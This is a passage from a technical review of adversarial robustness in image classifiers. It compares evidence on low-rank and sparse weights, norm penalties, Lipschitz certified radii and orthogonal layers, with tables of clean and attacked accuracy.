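Clean accuracy on MNIST changed little. It was 95.1% after ordinary training, 95.3% with the l1 penalty and 96.8% with a nuclear-norm penalty of 0.01. With both penalties at 0.01 it was 94.5%, and raising the nuclear-norm coefficient to 0.03 reduced it to 93.3%. PGD training gave 96.9%, but those networks had trained for longer because they had ordinary training first. The published accuracies do not include results for the joint penalty.

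The Fashion-MNIST experiment is more informative about rank. Langenberg and colleagues kept an l1 penalty of 0.01 on both convolutional layers and added a nuclear-norm penalty to the second. As they strengthened the nuclear-norm penalty, the fooling ratio fell significantly and the layer's effective rank fell considerably, but clean accuracy also fell.

| Training on Fashion-MNIST | Clean accuracy |
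|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.4% |
| l1 penalty on both convolutional layers | 89.2% |
| l1 penalty, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05 | 86.2% |
| l1 penalty, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.1 | 86.1% |
| l1 penalty, nuclear-norm penalty of 0.5 | 84.0% |
| Adversarial training with FGSM | 86.4% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 86.4% |

All three nuclear-norm penalties reduce clean accuracy at least as much as adversarial training does. The drop in clean accuracy at the strongest setting also makes that setting's fooling ratio look slightly better than it should.

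These results are good evidence that the combined penalties helped in these two networks. They are weaker evidence that low rank was the reason, because Langenberg and colleagues neither held the overall size of the weights fixed nor reported the largest singular values.

Their measurements of mutual information have the same problem. Mutual information here is how much a hidden layer's output reveals about the image. It fell on the MNIST network under both adversarial training and the penalties, and they interpret this as compression. But the estimate assumes noise of a fixed size in the hidden layer, so it also falls if the layer's outputs shrink.

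Langenberg and colleagues conclude that the penalties do not match adversarial training, and that low rank and sparsity "do not fully explain the success of adversarial training". They leave open whether another way of combining low rank and sparsity would work better.

### The retest on ResNet-18

Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2019), in *Truth or Backpropaganda?*, tested several common beliefs about neural networks, including that low-rank weights make them robust. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and changed the rank of its layers during 15 extra epochs (passes through the training data) at the end. To lower the rank, they set every singular value below a threshold to zero, retrained, and repeated the procedure. To raise the effective rank, they capped the singular values at a chosen limit. They did this after both ordinary training and adversarial training with seven-step PGD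 at a budget of 8/255, then attacked all the networks with 20-step PGD.

| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ε = 1/255 | Robust accuracy, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.66% | 31.98% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, rank lowered | 94.44% | 31.53% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, rank raised | 93.66% | 22.01% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training | 79.37% | 74.27% | 35.38% |
| Adversarial, rank lowered | 78.34% | 73.19% | 33.68% |
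| Adversarial, rank raised | 80.00% | 74.92% | 35.55% |

Lowering the rank of the ordinarily trained network changed its robust accuracy at 1/255 by 0.45 points, or 45 of the 10,000 test images, which is too small a difference to mean much without repeated runs. Adversarial training raised robust accuracy by 42 points. The fooling ratio is about 66% for the ordinary network, 67% for the low-rank network and 6% for the adversarially trained network.

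Goldblum and colleagues conclude that rank and robustness are not correlated, especially in adversarially trained models, but their results vary across networks and datasets. After ordinary training, raising the rank reduced ResNet-18's robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1/255 by ten points, and by about 12.5 points when they removed the skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it. The loss was smaller on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, where ResNet-18's robust accuracy fell from 17.5% to 16.95%. Lowering the rank kept robust accuracy within about one point of ordinary training in every network they tested at this budget.

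After adversarial training, the order reversed, and the high-rank networks did better than the low-rank ones by 0.2 to 2.5 points at 8/255 on both datasets, with and without skip connections. But they did not always beat ordinary adversarial training. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, raising the rank lowered robust accuracy from 17.81% to 16.80%. Low rank is therefore not necessary for robustness, since an adversarially trained network kept nearly all of its robustness when its rank increased.

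### How far the retest refutes the claim

The retest is strong evidence against a general rule that lower rank makes a network robust. It is weaker evidence against the penalties of Langenberg and colleagues, because Goldblum and colleagues lowered the rank in a different way.

| Operation | New singular values | Largest stretch | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5, 1, 0.2 | 5 | 1.21 |
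| Nuclear-norm step of 0.5 | 4.5, 0.5, 0 | 4.5 | 1.10 |
| Removing values below 0.5 | 5, 1, 0 | 5 | 1.18 |
| Cutting values down to 1 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 1 | 1.54 |

Truncation removes only the directions that the layer stretches least. It leaves the largest singular value unchanged, so the network's response to an attack should change little. A nuclear-norm penalty also reduces the large singular values, and it acts throughout training, when the network can still learn different features. The 15 extra epochs started from a network that had already learned non-robust features and used a learning rate of at most 0.001.

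The two groups also measured the rank of different matrices. Langenberg and colleagues rearranged the 32 filters of a convolutional layer into a matrix with one row per filter, while Goldblum and colleagues used the singular values of the whole map from the layer's input image to its output. A layer with a single 3 × 3 filter has a one-row filter matrix, whose effective rank is always 1. If only the filter's central weight is non-zero, however, the layer multiplies the image by a constant. For a 28 × 28 image, this map has 784 equal singular values and an effective rank of 28. A penalty on the filter matrix may therefore have little effect on the rank of the map.

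Several other conditions differed. Goldblum and colleagues did not add an l1 penalty, although the 2019 claim concerns weights that are both sparse and low-rank. Their network has about 11 million weights and classifies colour photographs, a much harder task than MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. At a budget of 8/255, the attack succeeded on every image for all three ordinarily trained networks, so only the results at 1/255 are useful for comparing them. That budget is about a thirteenth of the 0.05 used in the earlier experiments.

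The retest does not settle whether a combined penalty can help a small network on an easy dataset. But anyone proposing low rank as a substitute for adversarial training in ordinary image classifiers would have to explain why it did not narrow the 42-point gap.

### How low rank can help an attacker

Barsbey and colleagues argue that low rank can make a network easier to attack. A layer W with singular values σᵢ sends a perturbation a to

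Wa = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

where the vectors vᵢ are perpendicular directions of length 1 in the layer's input and the uᵢ are the corresponding directions in its output. An attacker who points a along v₁ gets the full stretch σ₁. If a few singular values dominate, the layer has a few directions along which small perturbations grow a great deal.

Whether low rank creates such directions depends on the overall size of the weights. Because the squared singular values sum to at most σ₁ times the nuclear norm,

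σ₁ ≥ ‖W‖_F / effective rank

A 400 × 400 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 20 and effective rank 20, and it stretches every vector by a factor of 1. If the Frobenius norm stays at 20 and the effective rank falls to 4, the matrix must stretch some vector by a factor of at least 5. Lowering that bound to 1 while the effective rank stays at 4 would require a Frobenius norm of 4.

A nuclear-norm penalty therefore has two opposing effects. It shrinks the weights, which lowers σ₁, and it concentrates them in fewer directions, which raises σ₁ relative to the Frobenius norm. In the small networks of 2019, the first effect may have been larger.

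Barsbey and colleagues give an upper bound in terms of compressibility, which measures how well a few large terms approximate the whole. For an h × h matrix, let t be the share of the nuclear norm that lies outside the k largest singular values. Let β be the relative drop from the first to the k-th, so that σₖ = (1 − β)σ₁. Then

‖W‖₂ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − β) · (√h / k) · ‖W‖_F

where ‖W‖₂ is the spectral norm, σ₁. The proof takes two steps. The k largest singular values add up to (1 − t)‖W‖∗, and each is at least (1 − β)σ₁, which bounds σ₁ in terms of the nuclear norm. The nuclear norm is in turn at most √h times the Frobenius norm.

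The bound grows as k shrinks, in line with the argument, but it is loose when the rank is low. If a 400 × 400 matrix has Frobenius norm 20 and four equal non-zero singular values, its spectral norm is 10. The formula gives an upper bound of 100, although the spectral norm can never exceed the Frobenius norm. The lower bound in the paper's appendix is more useful here. For a matrix of rank k, it is σ₁ ≥ ‖W‖_F/√k, which equals 10 in this example.

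For l∞ attacks, the relevant quantity is the largest l1 norm of any row, where each row holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit. If each row has at most s non-zero weights, the corresponding bound is

‖W‖∞ ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − β) · (√(hs) / k) · ‖W‖_F

with t, β and k now describing the l1 norms of the rows instead of the singular values. Sparser rows make s smaller and lower the bound, while concentrating the weights in fewer units makes k smaller and raises it. "Sparsity" can thus help or harm depending on whether it removes individual weights or whole units.

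A large σ₁ does not by itself make a classifier vulnerable. If the differences between classes also lie along v₁, the layer amplifies them as much as the attack. This is why a linear classifier with one output can have rank-one layers and still be as robust as possible to l2 attacks. Low rank does harm only if the concentrated directions amplify the attack more than the differences between classes.

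### Experiments with concentrated weights

Barsbey and colleagues tested this condition in their MNIST network, which had a nuclear-norm penalty and a fixed Frobenius norm. As they strengthened the penalty, the perturbations aligned more closely with the leading singular directions. The change an attack caused in the hidden layer also grew relative to the layer's output for the clean image, so the concentration amplified the attack more than the image.

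The same pattern appeared in two networks with one hidden layer of 400 units trained on CIFAR-10. Attacks on 100 images used all of the first 20 singular directions when there was no penalty, but concentrated on a few with a nuclear-norm penalty of 0.05. On one image, PGD found a strong direction within six steps. An attack that used only the network's outputs also found such directions, but needed about 200 steps.

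A nuclear-norm penalty would have taken too much computation on larger networks, so they lowered the rank by writing each layer as a product of two thinner matrices. In a network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units and in ResNet-18, both trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack fell as the layers became more compressible. In the retest by Goldblum and colleagues, by contrast, low rank made almost no difference after ordinary training. Factorisation restricts the network from the start of training, whereas truncation removes weak directions from a finished network.

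The clearest published figures concern concentration in units, which the group lasso penalty produces. This penalty sums the Euclidean lengths of a weight matrix's rows, which pushes whole rows towards zero. Barsbey and colleagues applied it while fine-tuning a pretrained vision transformer (ViT) on CIFAR-10 and a pretrained Swin Transformer on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Both networks process an image as a sequence of patches. They attacked both with an l∞ budget of 2/255.

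| Penalty strength | ViT, clean | ViT, attacked | Swin, clean | Swin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.0% | 38.3% | 88.9% | 38.4% |
| 0.001 | 92.6% | 36.2% | 87.7% | 36.0% |
| 0.01 | 89.3% | 21.9% | 88.0% | 32.6% |
| 0.05 | 87.3% | 12.3% | 88.1% | 15.5% |
| 0.1 | 82.9% | 11.1% | 87.5% | 8.3% |

The Swin results are especially telling because clean accuracy fell by only 1.4 points while accuracy under attack fell by 30.

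In ResNet-18, the standard group lasso still raised robustness slightly at low strengths, but lowered it at higher ones. Barsbey and colleagues attribute this to smaller weights, which help, and greater concentration, whose harm eventually outweighs that benefit. This could also reconcile their results with those of Langenberg and colleagues, who did not control weight size in their 2019 experiments. Nobody appears to have repeated those experiments with weight size held fixed.

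Barsbey and colleagues also separated the effect of weight size from that of concentration using universal adversarial examples, single perturbations that change the network's labels for many images. Increasing the Frobenius norm of the layers made the network more vulnerable to ordinary attacks but not to universal ones. Concentrating the weights in fewer units made it more vulnerable to both, as one would expect if all inputs shared a few sensitive directions.

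Adversarial training raised overall accuracy under attack but did not remove the harm from concentration. The ResNet-18 results showed the same pattern under FGSM, Square Attack and the full AutoAttack, so they do not depend on one attack's weaknesses.

Barsbey and colleagues tested a penalty similar to the combined penalty of 2019. On a two-class version of MNIST, they added an l1 penalty to networks with either a group lasso or a nuclear-norm penalty. The l1 penalty could offset the group lasso's harm under l∞ attacks, as their bound suggests, but it gave no such benefit with the nuclear-norm penalty. They tested the nuclear-norm combination with l2 attacks, however, while Langenberg and colleagues used l∞ attacks, so the two results do not directly conflict.

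### Low-rank training with controlled singular values

Engineers often want low-rank layers to save memory and computation, not to improve robustness. In *Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints*, Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues (2023) studied how to keep these savings without making the network more vulnerable. They measured sensitivity by the condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest non-zero one. When they trained LeNet-5 on MNIST with three existing low-rank methods, each removing 80% of the parameters, the layers' condition numbers rose drastically, while those in the full network rose only moderately. Savostianova and colleagues argue that the singular values grow very large to compensate for the missing parameters.

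Their method writes each layer as W = USVᵀ, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length 1 and S is a small square matrix. W then has the same non-zero singular values as S, so the trainer can control them without forming the large matrix. Each training step updates the three factors, restores the perpendicular columns of U and V, and moves the singular values of S back into a narrow band around a value s. If the band extends a distance r on either side, the condition number is at most

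(s + r)/(s − r)

For example, it cannot exceed 1.22 when s = 1 and r = 0.1. Savostianova and colleagues report that networks trained this way matched or exceeded both the clean and robust accuracy of the full network.

The theory behind the method bounds a network's relative sensitivity by the product of its layers' condition numbers, times a factor for the nonlinear functions. Relative sensitivity is the percentage change in the output for a given percentage change in the input. For low-rank layers, the bound holds only if the layer does not discard most of its input. For example, the matrix diag(1, 0) has condition number 1 because it has only one non-zero singular value. But it maps the input (0.01, 1) to (0.01, 0), so adding 0.01 to the first coordinate changes the input by 1% and doubles the output.

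The condition number can also change greatly when the map hardly does. Replacing diag(1, 0.01) with diag(1, 0) lowers it from 100 to 1, but changes the output for any unit vector by at most 0.01. The condition number is therefore an imperfect guide to robustness. Moreover, when Goldblum and colleagues flattened the spectrum of an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 by reducing its large singular values, robust accuracy at 1/255 fell from 32% to 22%. ResNet-18 uses batch normalisation to rescale the outputs of its convolutional layers, which can undo a reduction in their overall size. The weaker directions are then relatively stronger, which may help an attacker.

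*Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) also uses the form W = USVᵀ but controls the condition number by adding a penalty to the loss that depends only on the singular values of S. Stronger penalties bring the condition number towards 1 faster. The paper also tests the penalty on LoRA, a common low-rank method that does not keep the columns of its factors perpendicular. At similar compression, penalised LoRA networks were much less accurate than penalised networks with perpendicular columns, both on clean images and under an l2 version of FGSM. This makes sense because the singular values of S match those of the layer only if the columns of U and V are perpendicular and have length 1. However, FGSM takes only one step, so the comparison does not show how the networks would perform against a stronger attack.

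Barsbey and colleagues tried two other penalties that target concentration. One reduces the differences in size among the largest 5% of a layer's filters, and the other discourages the strongest output directions of one layer from lining up with the strongest input directions of the next. Both made compressible networks more robust. The researchers still doubt that such measures can fully remove the danger of concentrating a network's weights, and they recommend combining moderate pruning or rank reduction with other ways of making networks smaller, such as storing each weight with fewer bits.

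## Products of layer norms and Lipschitz bounds

The product of the layers' operator norms bounds a network's sensitivity even when there are nonlinear functions between the layers, whereas the norm of the layers' product does not. This bound gives a distance around each image within which no attack changes the label. In experiments, however, penalising layer norms has improved robustness only slightly at best and has sometimes reduced it. The bound has been most useful in networks designed around it.

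### From layer norms to a certified radius

Layer i makes the difference between two inputs, x and x′, at most ‖Wᵢ‖ times as long, and the bias cancels. Like ReLU, any other activation function with slope between −1 and 1, such as tanh or the absolute value, cannot lengthen the difference in the l1, l2 or l∞ norm. If F(x) is the vector of class scores after m layers,

‖F(x′) − F(x)‖ ≤ L·‖x′ − x‖, where L = ‖Wₘ‖ × … × ‖W₁‖

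To change the label, an attacker has to wipe out the lead of the predicted class over some rival. A change in the difference between two scores is the change in F multiplied by a vector that has a 1, a −1 and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length √2, so an l2 perturbation of length ε reduces the lead by at most √2·L·ε. No l2 perturbation shorter than

certified radius = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2·L)

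can therefore change the label. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on such networks, give the factor for any l_p attack as 2^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1. It equals 2 for l∞ attacks and 1 for l1 attacks.

Suppose three layers have spectral norms 2, 3 and 1.5, so L = 9. If the two highest scores for an image are 7 and 4, the certified radius is 3/(9√2), or about 0.24. Once L is known, computing the radius takes one forward pass and no attack. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that adversarial training offers no such guarantee.

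The guarantee ensures only that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the certified neighbourhood, even if that prediction is wrong. Researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least ε. This is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and it can be far too low because L may greatly exceed the true Lipschitz constant, as it did for the pair of linear layers that multiplied to the identity.

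### Shrinking the scores

Halving the last layer's weights and biases in the example lowers L from 9 to 4.5. It also lowers the lead from 3 to 1.5, so the certified radius is still 0.24. The predicted labels don't change either.

Training can thus reduce a penalty on L by shrinking the scores. The ordinary loss counteracts this because small scores give a high loss, so training balances the two. Robustness depends on the lead divided by L, but the penalty does not reward an increase in that ratio.

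In deep networks, L can be too large to certify a useful radius even after the layer norms are reduced. If each of 16 layers has spectral norm 2, L is 65,536. Reducing every norm by a tenth lowers L by 81%, to about 12,100, but a lead of 10 then certifies a radius of only 0.0006. Brau and colleagues point out that a more accurate estimate of L reveals a larger radius where one exists, but training also has to push the boundary away from the data.

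### Spectral penalties and Parseval networks

A penalty on a layer's spectral norm affects only its largest singular value, σ₁. If u₁ and v₁ are the corresponding output and input directions, the gradient of σ₁ with respect to the weights is u₁v₁ᵀ, and a small step along it does not change the other singular values. The penalty therefore flattens the layer's spectrum by reducing the largest values, whereas a nuclear-norm penalty lowers the rank.

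*Parseval Networks*, the best-known early method of this kind, pulls all of a layer's singular values towards 1. After each ordinary gradient step, it replaces W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, which changes each singular value σ to (1 + β)σ − βσ³. With β = 0.1, for illustration, a singular value of 2 falls to 1.4, one of 0.5 rises to 0.54, and one of 1 does not change. In residual networks, the method also replaces the sum of a layer's output and its shortcut with a weighted average, because the sum of two paths with norm 1 can have a norm as large as 2, while their average has a norm of at most 1.

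Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, point out that the published results for Parseval networks show only slight gains in most cases and losses in some. They also note that the method controls the norm of a convolutional layer's filter matrix, not the norm of the whole convolution. For example, a 3 × 3 filter with every weight equal to 1/3 has a filter matrix with a single row of length 1. But each output pixel is the sum of nine inputs, each multiplied by 1/3, so the filter multiplies a uniform image by 3, and the convolution has norm 3.

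### A penalty that ignores shifts of scale

In a ReLU network without biases, doubling one layer's weights and halving another's leaves the scores unchanged. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this makes weight decay ineffective in deep networks. If training balances the layers as cheaply as possible, the sum of squared weights in a network of m layers is

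m·(‖W₁‖_F² × … × ‖Wₘ‖_F²)^(1/m)

With 16 layers, doubling the norm of one layer raises this minimum by only 9%. They propose a penalty that stays the same when scale moves between layers:

R = λₑ·‖W₁‖_F² × … × ‖Wₘ‖_F² + λ_c·Σᵢ ‖Wᵢ‖₁/‖Wᵢ‖_F

For very deep networks, they use the logarithm of the product. The ratio in the second term is the effective sparsity that Langenberg and colleagues measured. This penalty therefore controls the size and sparsity of the weights separately, unlike an ordinary l1 penalty.

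The case against weight decay is weaker than it looks, because the minimum above rises and falls with the product. Once the layers are in balance, both penalties rank networks in the same order and differ only in how steeply they rise. The first term still falls when all the scores shrink together. Weight decay also uses Frobenius norms, which give a looser bound than spectral norms.

On MNIST, Liu and colleagues trained a network with two fully connected hidden layers. Under a ten-step PGD attack with an l∞ budget of 0.03, its accuracy was 87.7% with weight decay and 90.1% with the new penalty. When they also used adversarial training, accuracy was 93.9% with weight decay and 95.2% with the new penalty.

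Their CIFAR-10 results are less consistent for WRN-28-10, a wide 28-layer residual network. The table gives accuracy in percent, and "averaging" means the weighted average from Parseval networks.

| Penalty | Ordinary training: clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | Adversarial training: clean | PGD, ε = 0.01 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 92.2 | 21.3 | 2.0 | 89.4 | 72.6 | 41.0 |
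| Parseval, without averaging | 92.9 | 12.8 | 0.6 | 89.4 | 73.1 | 36.8 |
| Parseval, with averaging | 91.3 | 27.9 | 1.0 | 83.8 | 64.4 | 29.4 |
| Product penalty | 92.5 | 16.7 | 3.0 | 89.9 | 73.5 | 44.2 |
| Product penalty, with averaging | 89.1 | 30.9 | 12.4 | 87.7 | 70.2 | 45.4 |

Without adversarial training, the best penalty gained about ten points over weight decay at either budget, while adversarial training gained 51 points at the smaller budget and 39 at the larger. The product penalty without averaging did worse than weight decay at ε = 0.01. Under FGSM, a single-step attack, it appeared to do better at the same budget (50.3% against 47.2%), so testing with FGSM alone would have reversed the conclusion.

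Ten-step PGD is not a strong attack either. In these experiments, a VGG16 trained normally with weight decay kept 13.1% accuracy at ε = 0.03 (slightly below 8/255), and the product penalty raised this to 16.2%. Liang and Huang attacked comparable networks with AutoAttack and found almost no accuracy left at 4/255.

### The 1-path-norm

For a network with one hidden layer, there is a tighter bound that is almost as simple. Let Wᵢⱼ be the weight from input j to hidden unit i, and Vᵢₖ the weight from that unit to class score k. An l∞ perturbation of size ε changes the input to unit i by at most ε·Σⱼ|Wᵢⱼ|. The activation does not enlarge this change, and the outgoing weight multiplies it by |Vᵢₖ|. Adding up over all units and classes, the scores change by at most ε times

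P = Σ |Wᵢⱼ·Vᵢₖ| over all i, j and k

The 1-path-norm, P, is the sum of the absolute products of the weights along each path from an input through a hidden unit to a score. An l∞ perturbation changes the scores by a total of at most P times its size, so it cannot change the label if that product is smaller than the top score's lead over the second-highest score.

*Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (Latorre, Rolland and colleagues, 2020) proves that the 1-path-norm, P, never exceeds the product of the layers' norms. The product treats every hidden unit as if it had the largest total of incoming weights, while P uses each unit's own total. Suppose one unit's incoming weights total 8 and its outgoing weight is 0.25, while another's incoming weights total 1 and its outgoing weight is 4. P is 8 × 0.25 + 1 × 4 = 6, but the product is 8 × (0.25 + 4) = 34.

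Multiplying one unit's incoming weights by a number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves P unchanged. In a ReLU network without biases, it also leaves the scores unchanged. Rescaling every unit so that its incoming weights total 1 brings the product down to P, so P is the smallest product bound that such rescaling can reach. P is still not exact, because it ignores cancellation between units with opposite signs. It too falls when the scores shrink.

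Latorre and colleagues compared three methods: an l1 penalty on both layers, a 1-path-norm penalty, and a hard limit on the l∞ operator norm of each layer. They trained networks with 200 hidden units and a smooth activation function on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and Kuzushiji-MNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). For each strength of penalty or limit, they kept the learning rate with the lowest clean error, then attacked the networks with 40-step PGD at l∞ budgets from 0.05 to 0.3.

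All three methods could reach the lowest clean error, but at those settings the error under attack was much higher with the l1 penalty than with the other two. The 1-path-norm had "only a slight advantage" over the layerwise limit. Latorre and colleagues report these results as curves, without exact figures. This is one of the few direct tests of an l1 weight penalty in a nonlinear network under a multi-step attack. The result fits the theory, since a layer's entrywise l1 norm is only an upper bound on its l∞ operator norm, and the product of the operator norms is already a loose bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. The experiment did not include adversarial training, so the three methods can be compared only with one another.

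Penalizing the 1-path-norm also produces sparse weights. Latorre and colleagues found an exact equivalent of soft thresholding for this norm, which shrinks each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together. With one output, a thresholding step of strength 0.1 leaves at most 100 nonzero incoming weights on any hidden unit that stays connected to the output. The resulting sparsity was more closely associated with robustness than the sparsity from an l1 penalty, although on Kuzushiji-MNIST it was difficult to make the networks both sparse and accurate. The number of paths grows quickly with depth, so the researchers suggest penalizing pairs of consecutive layers in deeper networks, but they did not test this.

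### Norm penalties on convolutional networks

Liang and Huang tested the case for small norms on deeper networks. They trained VGG-11, ResNet-18, SENet-18 and RegNetX-200MF on CIFAR-10 without adversarial training and reduced the layer norms in four ways, each at four strengths. Two of these were weight decay and clipping each convolution's singular values at a fixed limit. The other two were versions of their own method, norm decay, which penalises the average of the layers' operator norms. One version uses the l∞ operator norm, and the other uses the l1 operator norm, which is the largest column sum of absolute weights.

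Every network had almost zero accuracy under AutoAttack at l∞ budgets of 8/255 and 4/255, so the comparison uses 1/255. The table gives percent accuracy under attack for each method's strongest setting and for the best of all 16 settings.

| Network | No penalty | Weight decay | Clipped singular values | l1 norm decay | l∞ norm decay | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 48.8 | 56.5 | 56.9 | 62.5 |
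| ResNet-18 | 37.0 | 28.2 | 35.2 | 24.5 | 20.0 | 43.2 |
| SENet-18 | 35.7 | 23.5 | 30.5 | 33.6 | 28.6 | 38.2 |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8 | 23.7 | 27.7 | 29.2 | 23.2 | 34.3 |

The strongest setting reduced robustness in all 16 cases, by 2 to 17 points, while clean accuracy often rose. For instance, with the strongest weight decay, ResNet-18 gained 1.1 points on clean images and lost 8.8 under attack.

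Weaker settings had mixed effects, and 22 of the 64 penalised networks were more robust than the unpenalised version. The largest gain was 6.2 points, for ResNet-18 with singular values clipped at 1.5. Liang and Huang give one figure per setting, and picking the best of 16 settings on the test images exaggerates the gain. In the retest by Goldblum and colleagues, adversarial training raised ResNet-18's accuracy by 42 points at the same budget, though under a weaker attack.

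These results are strong evidence against norm penalties as ordinarily applied, but weaker evidence against the bound itself. VGG-11 has eight convolutional layers, and if each has norm 0.5, together they shrink the difference between two images at least 256-fold. Yet VGG-11 with singular values clipped at 0.5 still classified 87.6% of clean images correctly. Either its scores were very small, or another part of the network restored their scale, as batch normalisation does in ResNet-18. In both cases, the norms can fall without increasing the lead relative to the true bound.

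Liang and Huang also dispute the reasoning behind the penalties, which is that large layer norms make the global Lipschitz constant large, that this makes the local constant near the data large, and that the network is then vulnerable. They prove that the first step can fail by showing that a ReLU network can have arbitrarily large layer norms and a Lipschitz constant of zero. For example, two hidden units with identical incoming weights and opposite outgoing weights cancel, however large the weights are.

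A network can also be robust despite a large Lipschitz constant. Liang and Huang prove that if images of different classes are always more than 2ε apart, some network with an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant classifies every image correctly under any attack of size ε. Such a network's output can change steeply in regions that contain no images. Small norms are therefore not necessary for robustness, but the certificate still holds, so a small product together with a large lead is sufficient.

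### Layer norms after adversarial training

Liang and Huang trained the same four architectures with PGD-based adversarial training and two variants of it, then computed the l∞ operator norm of every layer. The robust networks had norms similar to or larger than those of the ordinary networks, and the increase was especially clear in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. This suggests that small norms are not what makes networks robust, since adversarial training should otherwise produce them.

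Lamb, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Interpolated Adversarial Training*, also found that adversarial training raised the Frobenius norm of every layer and the spectral norm of most, in a six-layer fully connected network with 512 hidden units trained on Fashion-MNIST. Their method, which also trains on blends of pairs of images, avoided or reduced these increases. On CIFAR-10 it was about as robust as ordinary adversarial training, with roughly half the clean error. Adversarial training thus commonly produces large norms, but robustness does not seem to require the full increase.

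Lamb and colleagues explain the increase with linear regression. Gradient descent that starts from zero only adds combinations of the training inputs to the weights, so it finds the solution with the smallest l2 norm. Adversarial perturbations point outside the span of the inputs, so training on them adds other components to the weights. In the earlier example with data along (2, 1, 1), the weights that were more robust to an l∞ attack also had the larger l2 norm. l∞-adversarial training should therefore raise Frobenius norms even when it works well. This does not explain the larger l∞ norms that Liang and Huang found.

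Neither group divided the norms by the margins between class scores. If the margins grew in proportion to the norms, the certified radius would stay the same. The measurements show that adversarial training does not work by making layer norms small, but they cannot show whether it improves the ratio of margins to norms, which determines the certified radius.

Larger norms are compatible with what Langenberg and colleagues observed, because effective sparsity and effective rank do not depend on scale. Another measurement by Lamb and colleagues fits less well with the idea that adversarial training compresses what a network represents. For each digit, they took the outputs of an early 30-unit layer in a five-layer network trained on MNIST, and divided the sum of the outputs' singular values by the largest. The ratios for the ten digits were between 2.9 and 3.7 after ordinary training and between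 3.9 and 6.8 after PGD training, so the outputs varied in more directions after PGD training.

### Fixing the norm and training for the lead

The best results from layer norms come from networks in which every layer has norm 1 by construction. An ordinary network can be compared with these by dividing its scores by its bound L, which gives it a bound of 1 without changing its labels. If the rescaled network's top score leads the next by g, its label is certified within an l2 radius of g/√2. The original network needs a lead of L·g to certify the same radius.

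With two classes, a cross-entropy loss of 0.01 requires a lead of 4.6. If L is 1,000, a g of 0.0046 is enough, and the certified radius is about 0.003. If L is 1, g must be 4.6, and the radius is about 3.3. Ordinary training can therefore lower the loss by raising L, without moving the decision boundary away from the images. Fixing L at 1 prevents this, so a larger lead always means a larger certified radius.

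A penalty on L discourages large values, and in principle a strong enough penalty would hold L at the same value as a constraint would. But a penalty on the sum of the layers' norms can leave their product large, and a penalty on the weights alone does not limit the rescaling in batch normalisation. In an ordinary network, the bound is also so loose that forcing it down to 1 pushes the true Lipschitz constant far below 1, which shrinks the top class's lead in score over the other classes.

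The constraint alone does not make the radius large, so the loss has to reward a larger lead. One option is the hinge loss, max(0, τ − lead), which is zero for an image once its lead reaches τ and its certified radius reaches τ/√2. Another is to subtract √2·L·ε from the lead before computing the loss. This has the same form as adversarial training of a linear classifier, with L in place of the dual norm of the weights. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial training of a deep network minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss, because the attack may miss the worst perturbation. Subtracting √2·L·ε instead gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss and does not require an attack.

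Cross-entropy works as well if the trainer first multiplies the scores by a constant T. With T = 1, leads of 0.3 and −0.3 give slopes of 0.43 and 0.57, so correctly and incorrectly classified images count about equally. With T = 20, the slopes are 0.002 and 0.998, so training concentrates on the misclassified images. A small T favours large radii for easily classified images, and a large T favours clean accuracy.

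### Making the bound tight

A norm of 1 in every layer is of little use if the whole network's Lipschitz constant is much smaller than 1. Orthogonal weight matrices avoid this loss because they preserve the length of every vector. The product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so its norm equals the product of their norms. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) report in *LipNeXt* that several designs that limit the norm without requiring orthogonality also have nearly orthogonal layers after training.

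All the singular values of an orthogonal matrix equal 1, so its effective rank is as high as its size permits. A nuclear-norm penalty instead pushes weight matrices toward low rank. The networks with the best l2 guarantees from layer norms are therefore nearly the opposite of the low-rank networks that Langenberg and colleagues proposed.

The activation function matters for the same reason. A ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but each of its two layers has spectral norm √2. Scaling both layers down to norm 1 gives |x|/2, which has only half the permitted slope. A network that uses the absolute value as its activation can compute |x| with layers of norm 1. Designers of these networks therefore prefer activations that preserve lengths better, such as variants of the absolute value or GroupSort, which sorts small groups of values instead of setting some to zero.

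Liang and Huang object that a small global Lipschitz constant limits what a network can fit. Their example is the function 1/x between 0.5 and 1, whose slope reaches 4 in magnitude, so no function with Lipschitz constant 1 can follow it closely. The objection is serious for regression. In classification, dividing all the scores by the network's Lipschitz constant L doesn't change any label, so the constraint by itself doesn't rule out any decision boundary that a network with a finite L can produce.

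A robust classifier with constant 1 also exists whenever the classes are more than 2ε apart. For two classes A and B, take

g(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / 2

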